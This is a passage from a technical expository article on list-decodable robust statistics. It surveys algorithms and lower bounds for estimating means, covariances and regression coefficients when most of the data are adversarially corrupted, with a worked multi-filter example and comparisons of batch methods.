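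The lower bound comes from a dataset in which nearby candidates share most of their supporting data. Half of the data form one Gaussian at the origin, and one candidate lies along each coordinate axis, at distance 2ε from the origin. The central Gaussian supplies most of the data each candidate needs to be consistent. It falls short only far out along the candidate's own axis, beyond a distance of t = ε + log(1/(2α))/(2ε), where little probability remains. The corrupter uses the other half of the data to fill these small gaps. For α = 0.1, that half can support about 107 candidates when ε is 0.5 and about 27,000 when ε is 0.25, provided that the data have at least that many coordinates. No list entry can be within ε of two candidates, so the list needs a separate entry for each. Once ε is small, halving it roughly doubles t. Gaussian tail probabilities shrink like exp(−t²/2), so the exponent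 again quadruples.

The upper and lower bounds have the same form, so the theorem settles how the list's length grows as α and ε shrink, but it gives only a rough idea of the length needed for any particular α and ε. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, this dataset requires a list of about 107 entries, whereas the counting argument gives an upper bound of about 10^20, even in the simple case where all candidates win equally often.

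## How is such a list computed?

The counting argument shows that a short list exists, but following it literally would require testing every point in space as a candidate mean. Efficient algorithms for mean estimation instead use the spread of the data. False data that shift the average a long way also increase the spread, which a learner can measure without knowing which observations are genuine.

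For data on a line, this fact is a short inequality. Let the honest observations make up a share α of the data, and let g be the gap between their mean and the mean of everything. The average squared distance of the honest observations from the overall mean is then at least g². They alone contribute at least αg² to the variance of the whole dataset, so

g ≤ √(variance/α).

If α is 0.1 and the variance is 4, the honest mean is at most 6.3 from the overall mean, whatever the corrupter did with the other 90%. With many coordinates, the inequality holds along every direction, so if the variance is small in all directions, the overall mean is a usable candidate. If the variance is large in some direction, the honest data can't account for all of it, because their own variance is bounded. The learner can then look for false data along that direction.

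When honest data are in the majority, an algorithm can keep deleting suspicious observations as long as it deletes more false ones than honest ones. That rule isn't enough when honest data are in the minority. If α is 0.1 and the algorithm deletes one honest observation for each false one, no honest data remain after it has deleted a fifth of the dataset. It therefore has to delete a much smaller fraction of the honest data than of the whole dataset. It also has to handle several groups of observations that all look honest.

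### A parameter for every observation

Charikar and colleagues met these requirements with a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. In ordinary fitting, all observations share one parameter vector w, and a single false one with an enormous loss can drag it anywhere. Charikar and colleagues instead give each observation i its own vector wᵢ and minimise

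Σ cᵢ fᵢ(wᵢ) + λ · trace(Y).

Here fᵢ is the loss of observation i, cᵢ is its weight, which starts at 1, and Y describes an ellipse around the origin that must contain every wᵢ. The trace of Y is the sum of the squared half-lengths of the ellipse's axes, and λ controls the penalty for a larger ellipse. Without this penalty, each wᵢ would fit only its own observation. The penalty grows when the parameters spread out in many directions.

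A corrupter can now influence the honest parameters only through the shape of the ellipse. But a false observation could still stretch the ellipse arbitrarily far if its loss were, say, 10¹⁰⁰ times the squared distance to some target. For each observation i, the algorithm therefore looks for an average of at least αn/2 of the fitted parameters that fits the observation nearly as well as wᵢ does. Such an average generally exists for honest observations, because there are αn of them and they resemble each other. If the best average fits much worse than wᵢ, the algorithm lowers the observation's weight in proportion to the extra loss, then solves the program again.

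The algorithm stops once the trace of the ellipse is at most 6r²/α, where r is the radius of the region known to contain the answer. Until then, the average weight of the honest data falls at most half as fast as the average weight of all the data, so the honest data keep at least half of their weight. The final ellipse contains a parameter whose expected loss is within 18Sr/√α of the best possible, where S measures how much the gradients of the honest losses vary in any one direction. For mean estimation, S is about the standard deviation of the honest data. The ellipse is also small, with a trace of at most 60r² when α = 0.1, compared with 10,000r² for the full ball of radius r in 10,000 dimensions.

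For mean estimation, and other problems in which the loss rises steeply enough away from its minimum, Charikar and colleagues turn the ellipse into a list. They first find, for each observation, the parameter inside the ellipse that fits it best. The parameters for uncorrupted observations gather around the true parameter. The algorithm then clusters all the fitted parameters and runs the program again on each cluster, where r is smaller, until the error no longer depends on the original r. Each final cluster contributes one candidate to the list.

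The approach covers many kinds of prediction problem, but its guarantee is sometimes uninformative. Charikar and colleagues give the example of linear classification with a logistic loss, where their bound on the excess loss is of order 1/√α. A classifier with all its parameters at zero, which ignores its input, already has a loss of only about 0.69. The program also relied on the ellipsoid method, a general technique for convex problems that takes polynomial time but is very slow in practice.

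### The multi-filter

In 2017, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart introduced a more direct method for Gaussian data, the multi-filter. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard, 2020) extended it to any honest data with bounded covariance. Below, we assume that the honest data have variance at most 1 in every direction, which we can arrange by rescaling.

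Every observation starts with weight 1. The algorithm finds the direction in which the weighted data vary most and projects the data onto it, which turns each observation into a number. It then picks a central interval that leaves out at most a fraction α/8 of the weight at each end. The next step depends on the variance.

1. If the variance of the whole group is below a threshold of order log²(2/α), the algorithm outputs the group's weighted mean as a candidate.
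2. If the variance is above the threshold, but the data in and around the central interval have a small variance, the tails are to blame. The algorithm trims them by reducing each observation's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the interval. The most distant observation drops to zero.
3. If the central data are themselves widely spread, the algorithm chooses a cut point t and a margin R. One new group keeps everything above t − R and the other keeps everything below t + R, so observations within R of the cut belong to both.

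The algorithm then treats each new group in the same way, and abandons any group whose weight falls below α/2 of the original total.

Splitting could produce an enormous number of groups, so a group of weight W may be split into groups of weight W₁ and W₂ only if W₁² + W₂² is at most W². The squared weights of the final groups therefore add up to at most n². Each final group weighs at least αn/2, so there are at most 4/α² of them. To shorten the list further, the algorithm goes through the candidates and keeps each one only if it is far enough from those already kept, which leaves on the order of 1/α candidates.

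The overlap protects the honest data. If their projected mean is at or above t, the upper group includes every honest observation within R of that mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much data can lie far from the mean, at most a share 2/R² of the honest weight is further away. (The 2 allows for honest weight that earlier steps removed.) If the honest mean is below t, the same holds for the lower group. The cut must also remove at least a share 48 log₂(2/α)/R² of the total weight from each group. So in one of the two groups, the share of honest weight removed is at least 24 log₂(2/α) times smaller than the share of total weight removed. For α = 0.3 that factor is about 66, so a step that halves the group removes less than 1% of the honest weight.

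Trimming preserves the same ratio. The honest mean must lie in or near the central interval, because otherwise most of the honest data would be in one of the tails, and the tails contain too little data for that. The honest data therefore have a small average squared distance from the interval, while the average over the whole group is large. Trimming reduces weights gradually because honest data with bounded variance can include some distant values, and deleting every distant point might remove too many honest ones.

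A group's weight can halve only about log₂(2/α) times before the algorithm abandons it. Diakonikolas and colleagues add up the honest weight lost over those halvings and show that the honest data keep three quarters of their weight along at least one path of splits and trims. A group with this much honest weight is heavy enough to keep, so that path ends by outputting a candidate. The inequality at the start of this section then bounds the candidate's error by a multiple of log(1/α)/√α, which exceeds the smallest possible error by a factor of order log(1/α).

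The 2020 paper shows that the algorithm can always find a permissible cut when it reaches the third case. If no cut satisfied both conditions, the data would have to thin out quickly on either side of the median. The central data would then have a small variance, so the group would belong in one of the first two cases.

### Ten readings by hand

Take the readings 0, 1, 2, 26, 50, 51, 52, 100, 101 and 102. Three are honest, so α is 0.3. Suppose the honest ones are the last three, though the learner isn't told this. The overall mean is 48.5 and the variance is about 1,557, so the inequality places the honest mean within about 72 of 48.5. This bound is correct but too wide to be of much use.

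To keep the arithmetic manageable, let the learner accept a group's mean when its variance is below 4, and trim when at least three quarters of the group lies in an interval with variance below 4. The ten readings satisfy neither condition, so the learner splits them. With a cut at 26 and a margin of 23, one group keeps the readings above 3 and the other keeps those below 49:

- 26, 50, 51, 52, 100, 101, 102
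- 0, 1, 2, 26

The reading of 26 appears in both groups. The groups contain 7 and 4 readings, so their squared sizes add up to 49 + 16 = 65, below the limit of 100. The larger group excludes 30% of the readings and the smaller one 60%, both above the 25% minimum that the rule sets for this margin.

In the smaller group, three of the four readings lie between 0 and 2. The fourth, 26, is the most distant, so trimming reduces its weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The variance falls from 118 to 0.67, and the first candidate is 1.

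The larger group needs another split. A cut at 76, again with a margin of 23, separates 100, 101 and 102 from 26, 50, 51 and 52. The squared sizes, 9 and 16, add up to 25, which is within the limit of 49. The first group gives the candidate 101. In the second, trimming removes 26 and leaves the candidate 51.

The list is 1, 51 and 101. On the path to 101, the honest readings lost nothing.

Both splits satisfy the published conditions, but the thresholds for accepting and trimming are much looser in the proof than here. At α = 0.3, the published rule would trim nothing from a group of fewer than 27 readings, because α/8 of such a group is less than one reading. The variance threshold contains a constant that the proof only requires to be large enough. On a dataset this small, the published version might well stop earlier and return cruder candidates.

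### From polynomial to almost-linear time

Reading a dataset of n observations with d coordinates takes about nd steps, and each round of the multi-filter takes only a little longer. But a round may remove only one observation, so a path can have n rounds, and there can be of order 1/α² paths. The worst-case total is therefore about n²d/α² steps. Diakonikolas and colleagues expected far fewer rounds on reasonable data, based on experiments with similar filters for data with an honest majority.

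Also in 2020, Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau reduced the dependence on n to nearly linear, with a running time of nd/αᶜ for some unspecified constant c. SIFT, another method from that year, has a running time of nd/α. Both methods project the data onto about 1/α directions at once, because that many may be needed to tell 1/α clusters apart. The projection alone takes about nd/α steps.

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, removed the factor of 1/α by going back to the multi-filter and its one-dimensional projections. One of the two problems they had to solve was that the algorithm could need many rounds. A single extreme observation can determine the direction of largest variance, and once the algorithm has dealt with it, another can take its place. The 2021 method draws random directions that favour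 all the high-variance directions at once. Each round therefore reduces the variance in many of them, and the number of rounds along a path grows only as a power of log d.

The other problem was the time needed to process many groups. In the 2020 version, a group is a set of weights on the full dataset, so even a group with little total weight can take nd steps to process. The 2021 version makes every group an actual subset, and deletes observations at random instead of gradually trimming their weights. Near the end there may be 1/α groups, but each contains only about αn observations, so processing all of them takes roughly as long as processing the original dataset once.

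The table compares these running times for n = 100,000, d = 1,000 and α = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Running time | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | nd | 10⁸ |
| Multi-filter, 2020 | n²d/α² | 10¹⁷ |
| SIFT, 2020 | nd/α | 10¹⁰ |
| Fast multi-filter, 2021 | n^(1+ε₀)d, here with ε₀ = 0.1 | 3 × 10⁸ |

The exponent ε₀ can be any fixed positive number, though the hidden constants may grow as ε₀ shrinks. The error guarantee is still of order log(1/α)/√α. These are worst-case bounds, so they give little indication of how the methods would compare on a typical dataset.

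### Sorting a mixture

Speed matters most for clustering mixtures. Any of k equally large groups could be the uncorrupted minority, so a single run with α = 1/k produces a candidate near every group's mean.

Charikar and colleagues used this in their original work to cluster groups whose means are about σ/√α apart, up to logarithmic factors, where σ² bounds the variance within each group. For k groups of equal size, the separation is about σ√k, which matched the best efficient methods for uncorrupted data at the time. Their method could split one real group into several clusters. They argue that this is unavoidable with an adversary, who can place a false group beside a real one.

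The 2021 method sorts 99% of the observations correctly when the means are about σ√k apart, again up to logarithmic factors. It requires only bounded covariance within each group and tolerates a share of outliers proportional to the size of the smallest group. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe it as the first improvement in running time for this problem in nearly two decades. Earlier algorithms began by finding the k directions in which the data vary most, which takes about ndk time, and k can be in the hundreds or thousands for large image collections.

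The algorithm must still narrow down the candidates, but distances in high dimensions are misleading. With 10,000 coordinates, an observation can easily be 100σ from its own group's mean, while the means of 100 groups may be only a little more than 10σ apart. The algorithm therefore measures distances within the space that the candidates span, which has on the order of k dimensions. There, an observation has a good chance of being within a multiple of σ√k of its group's mean. The algorithm uses these distances to discard candidates far from every true mean and to decide which of the rest belong to the same group.

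The same reasoning applies to networks. Charikar and colleagues treat each member's list of connections as an observation, so members of the same community are draws from the same distribution. Their method approximately recovers every community, even when some members' connections are arbitrary, if the average member has on the order of 1/α³ connections, up to a logarithmic factor. The best efficient methods for uncorrupted networks needed about 1/α². If each community holds a tenth of the members (α = 0.1), the two requirements are 1,000 and 100 connections, ignoring constants.

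### Sum-of-squares methods and harder targets

Filtering works for estimating means because the learner knows that the honest data has variance at most 1, so a variance of 1,000 must be caused by corrupted data. If the learner is estimating the covariance itself, it has no such bound, and a direction of very large variance might come from the honest data.

Many algorithms for such problems use the sum-of-squares method, which begins by describing the honest group with equations. Each observation gets a variable that is 1 if it belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Further conditions require the group to contain αn observations and to have the statistical properties of honest data. Every solution is a group that could be the honest one, but trying all possible groups would take exponential time.

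The method computes a table of numbers that behave like averages over solutions, which is weaker than finding a solution. The table has one entry for each product of up to k variables, and the entries must imply a non-negative average for the square of any polynomial of low enough degree. Finding such a table is a convex problem. The numbers may not be averages over any real set of groups, but they satisfy every inequality that has a short enough proof by squares. For instance, x² + 1 is at least 2x because the difference is (x − 1)². If a proof of this kind shows that every plausible group must resemble one of a few candidates, the algorithm can recover those candidates from the table.

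The computation is demanding because the table is so large. With 1,000 observations, there are about 41 billion products of four different variables, and a smaller honest share generally requires longer products.

Ivkov and Kothari (2022), in *List-decodable Covariance Estimation*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for the covariance of Gaussian data. The number of observations it needs grows as d raised to a power of 1/α, and its running time grows as n raised to a power of 1/α. The list's length can be exponential in a power of 1/α but does not depend on d. The paper also allows a stronger adversary than usual, one that can replace any (1 − α)n observations of a clean sample, so the remaining clean data may be a biased selection.

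In every direction, one candidate on the list has a variance within a factor polynomial in 1/α of the true variance. Some error of this kind is unavoidable, because the density of a Gaussian with standard deviation α, scaled down to a share α of the data, fits underneath that of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. If α is 0.1, a dataset that looks like a perfect standard Gaussian could be entirely uncorrupted, with a true variance of 1, or only a tenth of it could be uncorrupted, with a true variance of 0.01, which is 100 times smaller.

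The method also requires a sum-of-squares proof that uncorrupted data do not cluster near any flat surface. Ivkov and Kothari could confirm this only for Gaussians and other distributions that are rotationally symmetric, possibly after stretching.

In subspace recovery, the honest data lie in an unknown subspace, like points on a tilted sheet of paper in a room, and the learner has to find that subspace. Raghavendra and Yau gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 2020 with a squared error of order 1/α⁵. At α = 0.1 that is 100,000, ignoring constants. The squared error in this measure can never exceed d, the number of coordinates, so the guarantee is only informative when d is larger than that. Bakshi and Kothari later gave an algorithm that achieves any error η, but the exponent in its running time is proportional to log(1/η)/α⁴, so reaching an error that shrinks as d grows takes more than polynomial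 time.

Ivkov and Kothari's covariance algorithm also solves this problem. If the honest data have no variance in some direction, a candidate that is correct up to a factor must also have zero variance there, so it identifies the subspace exactly. The target error then multiplies the running time by only a power of log(1/η). The same argument improves earlier results for linear regression.

All of these running times are polynomial in d only when α is fixed. Ivkov and Kothari cite lower bounds suggesting that even clustering Gaussian mixtures with no outliers takes time at least d raised to a multiple of 1/α. Those bounds apply to statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, so they are strong evidence of difficulty but not a proof for every algorithm.

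### Computing a high-accuracy list

Sum-of-squares methods don't easily yield the more accurate lists that Chen and colleagues proved possible in 2025, because the proof depends on Gaussian isoperimetry, which is hard to express with squares. Their algorithm for Gaussian data instead starts by running an earlier method to get a short list of rough candidates, then treats each in turn as the origin. The true mean is within a constant multiple of √log(1/α) of at least one candidate.

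Next, the algorithm looks for a small set of directions that could contain the mean. It uses Hermite polynomials, which begin x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. If x is Gaussian with variance 1 and mean m, the k-th polynomial has an average of mᵏ, which is zero when m is zero. The average of its square also grows with m, by a factor of about exp(c√k·|m|) for some c. Because the honest data make up only a share α of the total, a shift of ε can be detected only if this factor is well above 1/α. That requires k to be of order log²(1/α)/ε². The length of the list depends on the same quantity.

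Corrupted data can distort these averages, so the algorithm filters the data first. While an average is too large, the algorithm removes an observation at random, with a probability that depends on how much the observation contributes to the excess. Uncorrupted observations contribute only a tiny part of the total, so almost all of them remain. Once no average is too large, only a limited number of directions can still have a strong signal. These directions span a subspace that passes within ε of the true mean and whose dimension depends on α and ε but not on d.

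Inside this subspace, the algorithm can feasibly check every point on a fine grid. For each point, it solves a convex program to see whether some weighting of the data, with total weight αn, has nearly the same moments around that point as a Gaussian centered there. It keeps a point that passes only if the point is at least ε/2 from those already kept. The counting argument with Voronoi cells then limits the number of points kept, because data with nearly Gaussian moments put nearly as much probability in each cell as a Gaussian would.

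For fixed α and ε, the running time is polynomial in d, which no earlier algorithm had achieved at this accuracy. But the exponent is a multiple of log²(1/α)/ε², and the running time also has a term that is doubly exponential in roughly the same quantity. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, k is about 2,100 in the proof, which uses polynomials of up to twice that degree. Nobody could run the algorithm with those settings, so the result is only theoretical for now.

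## What is gained when each source supplies many observations?

Mean estimation requires extreme resources only for very high accuracy, but linear regression requires a lot of resources even for low accuracy, at least when every observation comes from a different source.

In linear regression, each observation pairs a vector x of d inputs with an output y. For a house, x might hold the floor area, the age and the distance from the station, and y the price. Honest observations follow the rule

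y = β·x + noise,

where β·x multiplies each input by its own coefficient and adds up the results, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The learner wants the coefficient vector β. In list-decodable linear regression, only a share α of the observations follow the rule, and the learner returns a short list of candidates for β.

An uncorrupted observation is a rough estimate of the mean in mean estimation, but in regression it gives only one equation in d unknowns, which many coefficient vectors satisfy exactly.

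### One observation per source

Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari gave an early method in *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2019), and Raghavendra and Yau gave another in 2020. Both use sums of squares. The number of observations they need is d raised to a multiple of 1/α⁴, and the exponent in their running times is a multiple of 1/α⁸. At α = 0.1, 1/α⁴ is 10,000. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues proved in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) that, with unlimited computing time, far fewer observations are enough for Gaussian inputs, on the order of d/α³. With d = 100 and α = 0.1, that is 100,000, ignoring constants.

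The inputs have to vary enough for a short list to work. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and in the honest half of the data y equals the i-th input. If the corrupter sets y to minus the i-th input in the other half, y becomes a fair coin toss unrelated to x, whatever i is, so the list needs an entry for each of the d possibilities. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* shows more generally that if as much as a share α of the honest inputs can be perpendicular to some direction, there are cases in which no list shorter than d works. Gaussian inputs avoid the problem. In this example, the absolute value of y would always match that of the i-th input, which would reveal i.

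Even with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, a short list leaves an error of order σ/α, up to logarithmic factors. To see roughly why, suppose σ = 1, α = 0.1, and y is noise with a standard deviation of 10, unrelated to x. If β has length 10, honest outputs cluster around β·x with a standard deviation of 1. Their density there is about ten times that of the noise, so the honest density scaled down to a tenth fits under the noise density. A tenth of the same dataset could therefore be honest data for any direction of β, and there are too many directions for a short list to cover.

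### The statistical query lower bound

Diakonikolas and colleagues also gave evidence that the long running times are hard to avoid. Their lower bound, like those for clustering mixtures, applies to statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm picks a function with values between −1 and 1, for instance one that is 1 when y and the first input are both positive and 0 otherwise. It then receives the average of that function over the data distribution, with an error of at most a tolerance τ. Estimating the average this precisely from real data takes about 1/τ² observations, so a tolerance of 0.001 requires about a million. Many standard techniques fit this description, including spectral methods, moment methods and local search.

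Suppose β has length at most 1, σ is at most α, and the learner wants its list to contain an entry within 1/4 of β. By the 2021 theorem, a statistical query algorithm must then make exponentially many queries, return an exponentially long list (both exponential in some power of d), or make at least one query with a tiny tolerance. Unless σ is also tiny, answering a query with such a tolerance takes a number of observations of order d raised to a multiple of 1/√α.

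The proof constructs false data that hide the direction of β. Among honest observations with a given output y, the inputs are standard Gaussian in every direction except along β, where they cluster around a value proportional to y. The corrupter adds false inputs so that the combined distribution along β matches a standard Gaussian in mean, variance and many higher moments. Queries that depend only on those moments then get nearly the same answers for every β. Hiding β takes more false data when y is large, but large outputs are rare enough that the total stays within the corrupter's share.

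The bound doesn't rule out every possible algorithm, although the paper extends it to tests based on low-degree polynomials, another broad class. There is also a large gap between the bound and the known methods. At α = 0.1, 1/√α is about 3 and 1/α⁴ is 10,000, so much faster algorithms could still exist. The bound also doesn't apply to the easier problem of sorting a mixture in which every group follows its own regression rule. For k equally large, well-separated groups with Gaussian inputs, an algorithm from 2020 runs in time that grows only slightly faster than a power of k.

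*List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (2025) claims a fast algorithm that needs only about d/α single observations and whose error goes to zero as the sample grows. For arbitrary corruption, this contradicts the proven lower bound of order σ/α on the error of any method that outputs a short list. Until someone reconciles the two, the claim isn't a good reason to think the problem is easy.

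### Averaging within a source

The lower bound assumes that the corrupter can choose each false observation separately. Now suppose that each source supplies n observations and is either honest or corrupted as a whole.

In mean estimation, averaging an honest source's n observations reduces the standard deviation in every direction from σ to σ/√n. The learner can treat each source's average as one observation and run a list method such as the multi-filter on the averages. The error then falls from order σ/√α to order σ/√(αn).

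With σ = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 100, the error falls from about 3.2 to about 0.32, ignoring constants. Collecting a hundred times as many single observations from separate sources would leave it at about 3.2, because the limit for single observations holds at any sample size. The corrupter still controls 90% of the averages and can put them anywhere, so the list still needs about ten entries. But the honest averages now lie close together, so the learner can mistake a false group for the honest one only if the false group is much closer to the true mean than before.

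In regression from batches, each of m sources supplies n pairs of inputs and outputs. At least αm sources are honest, and all their pairs follow the rule with the same β. The other sources may send anything, including data that depend on the honest data. If n is 1, this is the single-observation problem. If n is well above d, one honest source's data are enough to find β, so the learner can fit a few times 1/α randomly chosen sources separately and return the results as a list. The difficult cases are in between. On a film site, for instance, most users rate too few films for anyone to learn their tastes from their own ratings alone.

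### Regression with batches of moderate size

*Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this problem. For a candidate vector w, the algorithm computes each source's gradient, which describes how the source's average squared error changes as w changes. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the gradients of honest sources average to w − β. The algorithm looks for a group of sources and a candidate w for which the group's average gradient is nearly zero, and uses the multi-filter to keep the group's gradients close together. It also limits the influence of very large prediction errors, so that a few extreme honest observations can't dominate.

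Let D be the distance from w to β. The gradients of honest sources vary by about (D + σ)/√n, so false sources in the group can shift its average by about (D + σ)/√(αn). This leads to a bound of the form

D ≤ C(D + σ)/√(αn)

for some constant C. If √(αn) is at least 2C, the D on the right contributes at most D/2, and the bound becomes D ≤ 2Cσ/√(αn). If √(αn) is below C, every possible D satisfies the inequality, so it gives no information. This is why the method needs n to be well above 1/α.

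The full theorem requires n to be of order log²(2/α)/α and gives an error of order σ·log(2/α)/√(αn). With the remaining constants set to 1 and α = 0.1, each source needs about 90 observations, and the error at n = 100 is about 0.95σ. With only one observation per source, the error cannot fall below order σ/α, or 10σ, even with unlimited data and computing time. So batches improve the best achievable accuracy as well as the running time. They also let each source hold back a few observations and use them to find the list entry that fits it best, which is useful if a service has several kinds of users.

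Three years later, *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) reduced the required batch size. The method starts by averaging y·x within each source. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the expected value of this average is β, so regression becomes mean estimation. Averages from honest sources vary by about (‖β‖ + σ)/√n, where ‖β‖ is the length of β. A list method that uses only the variance has an error about 1/√α times that, so it again needs n above 1/α to improve on guessing zero, which has an error of ‖β‖.

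As with single observations, bounds on higher moments reduce the factor 1/√α, because they limit how far a fraction α of the honest averages can lie from the mean. With bounds on moments of order 2k, a sum-of-squares method replaces 1/√α with α^(−3/k). For k = 12 and α = 0.0001, the factor falls from 100 to 10. Because the error also contains 1/√n, the same error can then be reached with batches a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. The method only works with moment bounds that have a short sum-of-squares proof, so Diakonikolas and colleagues first had to find such a proof of the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality, a standard bound on the moments of sums.

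One round of this gives a list with an entry b whose distance from β is at most half the length of β. The algorithm then subtracts b·x from every y, which leaves a regression problem with a shorter true coefficient vector, β − b. It does this for every entry, since the good one hasn't been identified, and repeats the process until the error falls to the noise level.

Each round multiplies the number of candidates by about 1/α, so at α = 0.1 three rounds would produce about 1,000. The algorithm therefore prunes the list after every round. It keeps a candidate only if it can assign that candidate close to an α share of the sources, and the candidate fits nearly all of those sources better than any distant candidate does. Two distant candidates can't both be the better fit for the same source, so the groups of sources assigned to them barely overlap. As with means, this leaves at most on the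 order of 1/α candidates that are far apart.

The table compares the two methods. It ignores constants, and the number of sources for the 2022 method assumes the smallest permitted batches.

| | Gradient method, 2022 | Higher-moment method, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations per source (n) | log²(1/α)/α | k²α^(−6/k) |
| Number of sources | d/α³, up to logarithms | (kd)^(O(k))/α + 1/α³, up to logarithms |
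| Error | σ·log(1/α)/√(αn) | kσα^(−3/k)/√n |
| Length of list | 1/α² | 1/α |
| Running time | polynomial in d, n and 1/α | polynomial for fixed k, with an exponent that grows with k |

The 2025 method allows smaller batches when α is very small, but not necessarily at moderate values. At α = 0.1 and k = 12, the formula k²α^(−6/k) gives about 455 observations per source, more than the 90 from the earlier formula. The formula also omits constants that include the moment bounds, which can grow quickly with k. The 2025 method makes the stronger assumption that many moments of the inputs are bounded, whereas the 2022 method needs bounds on only four.

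Diakonikolas and colleagues can reduce n to about log²(1/α) by letting k grow as α shrinks, but the running time is then no longer polynomial. They also argue informally that an efficient method is unlikely to work with batches much smaller than log(1/α). Anyone with single observations can group them at random into artificial batches. If a tenth of the observations are honest, a random pair is entirely honest with probability 1%, so a method that could handle pairs with α = 0.01 would also solve the single-observation problem with α = 0.1. An efficient method for very small batches would therefore probably conflict with the statistical query bound.

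Much smaller batches are enough when there is no adversary. *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (Jain, Sen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the data come from several groups, some of which may follow no regression rule. Its method needs many batches of two observations and a smaller number of medium-sized batches of about 1/√α observations, up to logarithmic factors. For α = 0.01, a medium-sized batch has about 10 observations, compared with at least 100 for the 2022 method. The method uses the small batches to narrow down the directions in which the gradient could lie, and the medium-sized ones to work out which sources belong together. On simulated data, it did better than an earlier method that requires Gaussian inputs. Its guarantee doesn't cover sources that coordinate their answers to mislead the learner.

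### More sources or more data per source

For both regression methods, once there are enough sources, the error depends on n but not on the number of sources. The best-known results on this limit come from Qiao and Valiant and from Konstantinov and colleagues. Both papers guarantee that their algorithms work only when a minority of sources is corrupted. The limits they prove still apply when a majority is corrupted, because a corrupter who controls more sources can do at least as much damage.

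Qiao and Valiant consider sources that each report n draws from the same unknown distribution over a finite set of values. A coin example shows how corruption limits accuracy. Suppose a tenth of the sources are corrupted and each source reports 50 tosses. Honest sources report slightly fewer heads on average if the coin lands heads 49.5% of the time than if it lands heads 50.5% of the time, but the total variation distance between the two distributions of 50 tosses is at most 0.1. The corrupted sources can therefore choose their reports so that both coins produce exactly the same mixture of reports. Even with infinitely many sources, the learner can't tell the coins apart, so its estimate is off by at least half a percentage point for one of them.

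If each source reports 5,000 tosses, the corrupter can hide a difference of only 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. In general, when each source reports n tosses, a corrupter who controls a share ε of the sources can hide a difference of ε/√(2n). The hidden difference shrinks with n because comparing whole batches makes a small difference between two coins about √n times larger, while the share of corrupted sources stays the same.

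Qiao and Valiant matched this limit up to a constant factor with an algorithm that estimates the probability of every subset of the possible values, of which there are more than a billion when there are 30 values. In 2019, Chen and colleagues gave a method with an adjustable parameter t. Increasing t brings the method closer to the optimal dependence on ε, but the computation required grows rapidly. Jain and Orlitsky then found a polynomial-time method. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), it needs about s/ε² batches for a distribution over s values, up to logarithmic factors. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) considers target errors down to ε√(log(1/ε)/n), which is within a logarithmic factor of the limit. For a corrupted majority, Qiao and Valiant thought that a variant of their method might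 produce a list of about 1/α distributions, but left this open.

Konstantinov and colleagues found a similar pattern in prediction. Their method measures the discrepancy between each pair of sources, defined as the largest difference in average loss that any candidate predictor has between the two datasets. It keeps a source if its discrepancy with at least half of the others is small, then trains on all the sources it kept. When fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, every source kept resembles at least one uncorrupted source, so including it does little harm. A corrupted majority could pass this test by sending datasets that resemble each other.

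For N sources with n observations each, of which a share ε is corrupted, the error above that of the best predictor is typically of order

1/√((1 − ε)Nn) + ε/√n.

With 1,000 sources, 100 observations each and ε = 0.2, this is about 0.0235, compared with 0.1 for an honest source that learns only from its own data. Having a hundred times as many sources would reduce it only to about 0.0204, while a hundred times as much data per source would reduce it to about 0.0024.

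The second term of the formula is an upper bound, but no learner can avoid some term of this kind. Suppose 20 of 100 sources are corrupted and each source has 100 labelled examples. An input that makes up 0.25% of honest data appears in about 18 of the 80 honest sources. The corrupter can include it in 18 of its own sources with the opposite label and make the rest of their data look normal. The learner then can't tell which label is right. Adding sources of the same size, with the same fraction corrupted, keeps the two counts equal. But with 1,000 examples per source, the input appears in about 73 honest sources, which outnumber the 20 corrupted ones. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any learner there are cases in which the error exceeds ε/(8n) with probability above 1/20, however many sources there are. This bound shrinks faster with n than the ε/√n in their guarantee, so the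 exact rate remains open.

Merging the sources first removes the benefit of larger datasets. Suppose the same 100 sources have 100 examples each, and one input makes up 25% of honest data. The 80 honest sources then have about 25 correctly labelled copies of that input each, or 2,000 in total. The 20 corrupted sources can use all their examples to supply 2,000 copies with the opposite label. The two labels then appear equally often in the merged data, even though 80 sources support one label and only 20 support the other. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that merging can leave an error above ε/(8(1 − ε)), or about 3% for ε = 0.2, with probability above 1/20. This bound doesn't shrink as n grows.

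These two negative results hold for any number of honest sources, as long as at least one source is corrupted. In regression with an honest minority, merging has a further drawback, because it turns the problem back into regression from single observations.

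## How much trusted data does it take to pick the right candidate?

A learner with a list of ten candidates still has to choose one, and can't do so using only the dataset that produced the list. Charikar and colleagues proposed a semi-verified model, in which the learner has a small reference set of k observations known to come from the distribution of interest, in addition to the mostly corrupted dataset. They took the idea from semi-supervised learning, where a large unlabelled dataset reduces the number of labelled examples a learner needs. Here, a large, mostly corrupted dataset should reduce the number of trusted observations needed.

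### Turning lists into trusted data, and back

Charikar and colleagues argued informally that a learner can choose from a list of m candidates with about log m trusted observations. They also argued informally for the converse, that a method that needs k trusted observations can produce a list of about (1/α)^k candidates with none.

The converse has the shorter proof. The learner sets aside part of the corrupted dataset, picks k observations from it at random, and runs the method on the rest as if those k were trusted. With probability about α^k all of them are honest, and the method then works as designed. If the learner does this N times and lists every result, the chance that no attempt used purely honest data is

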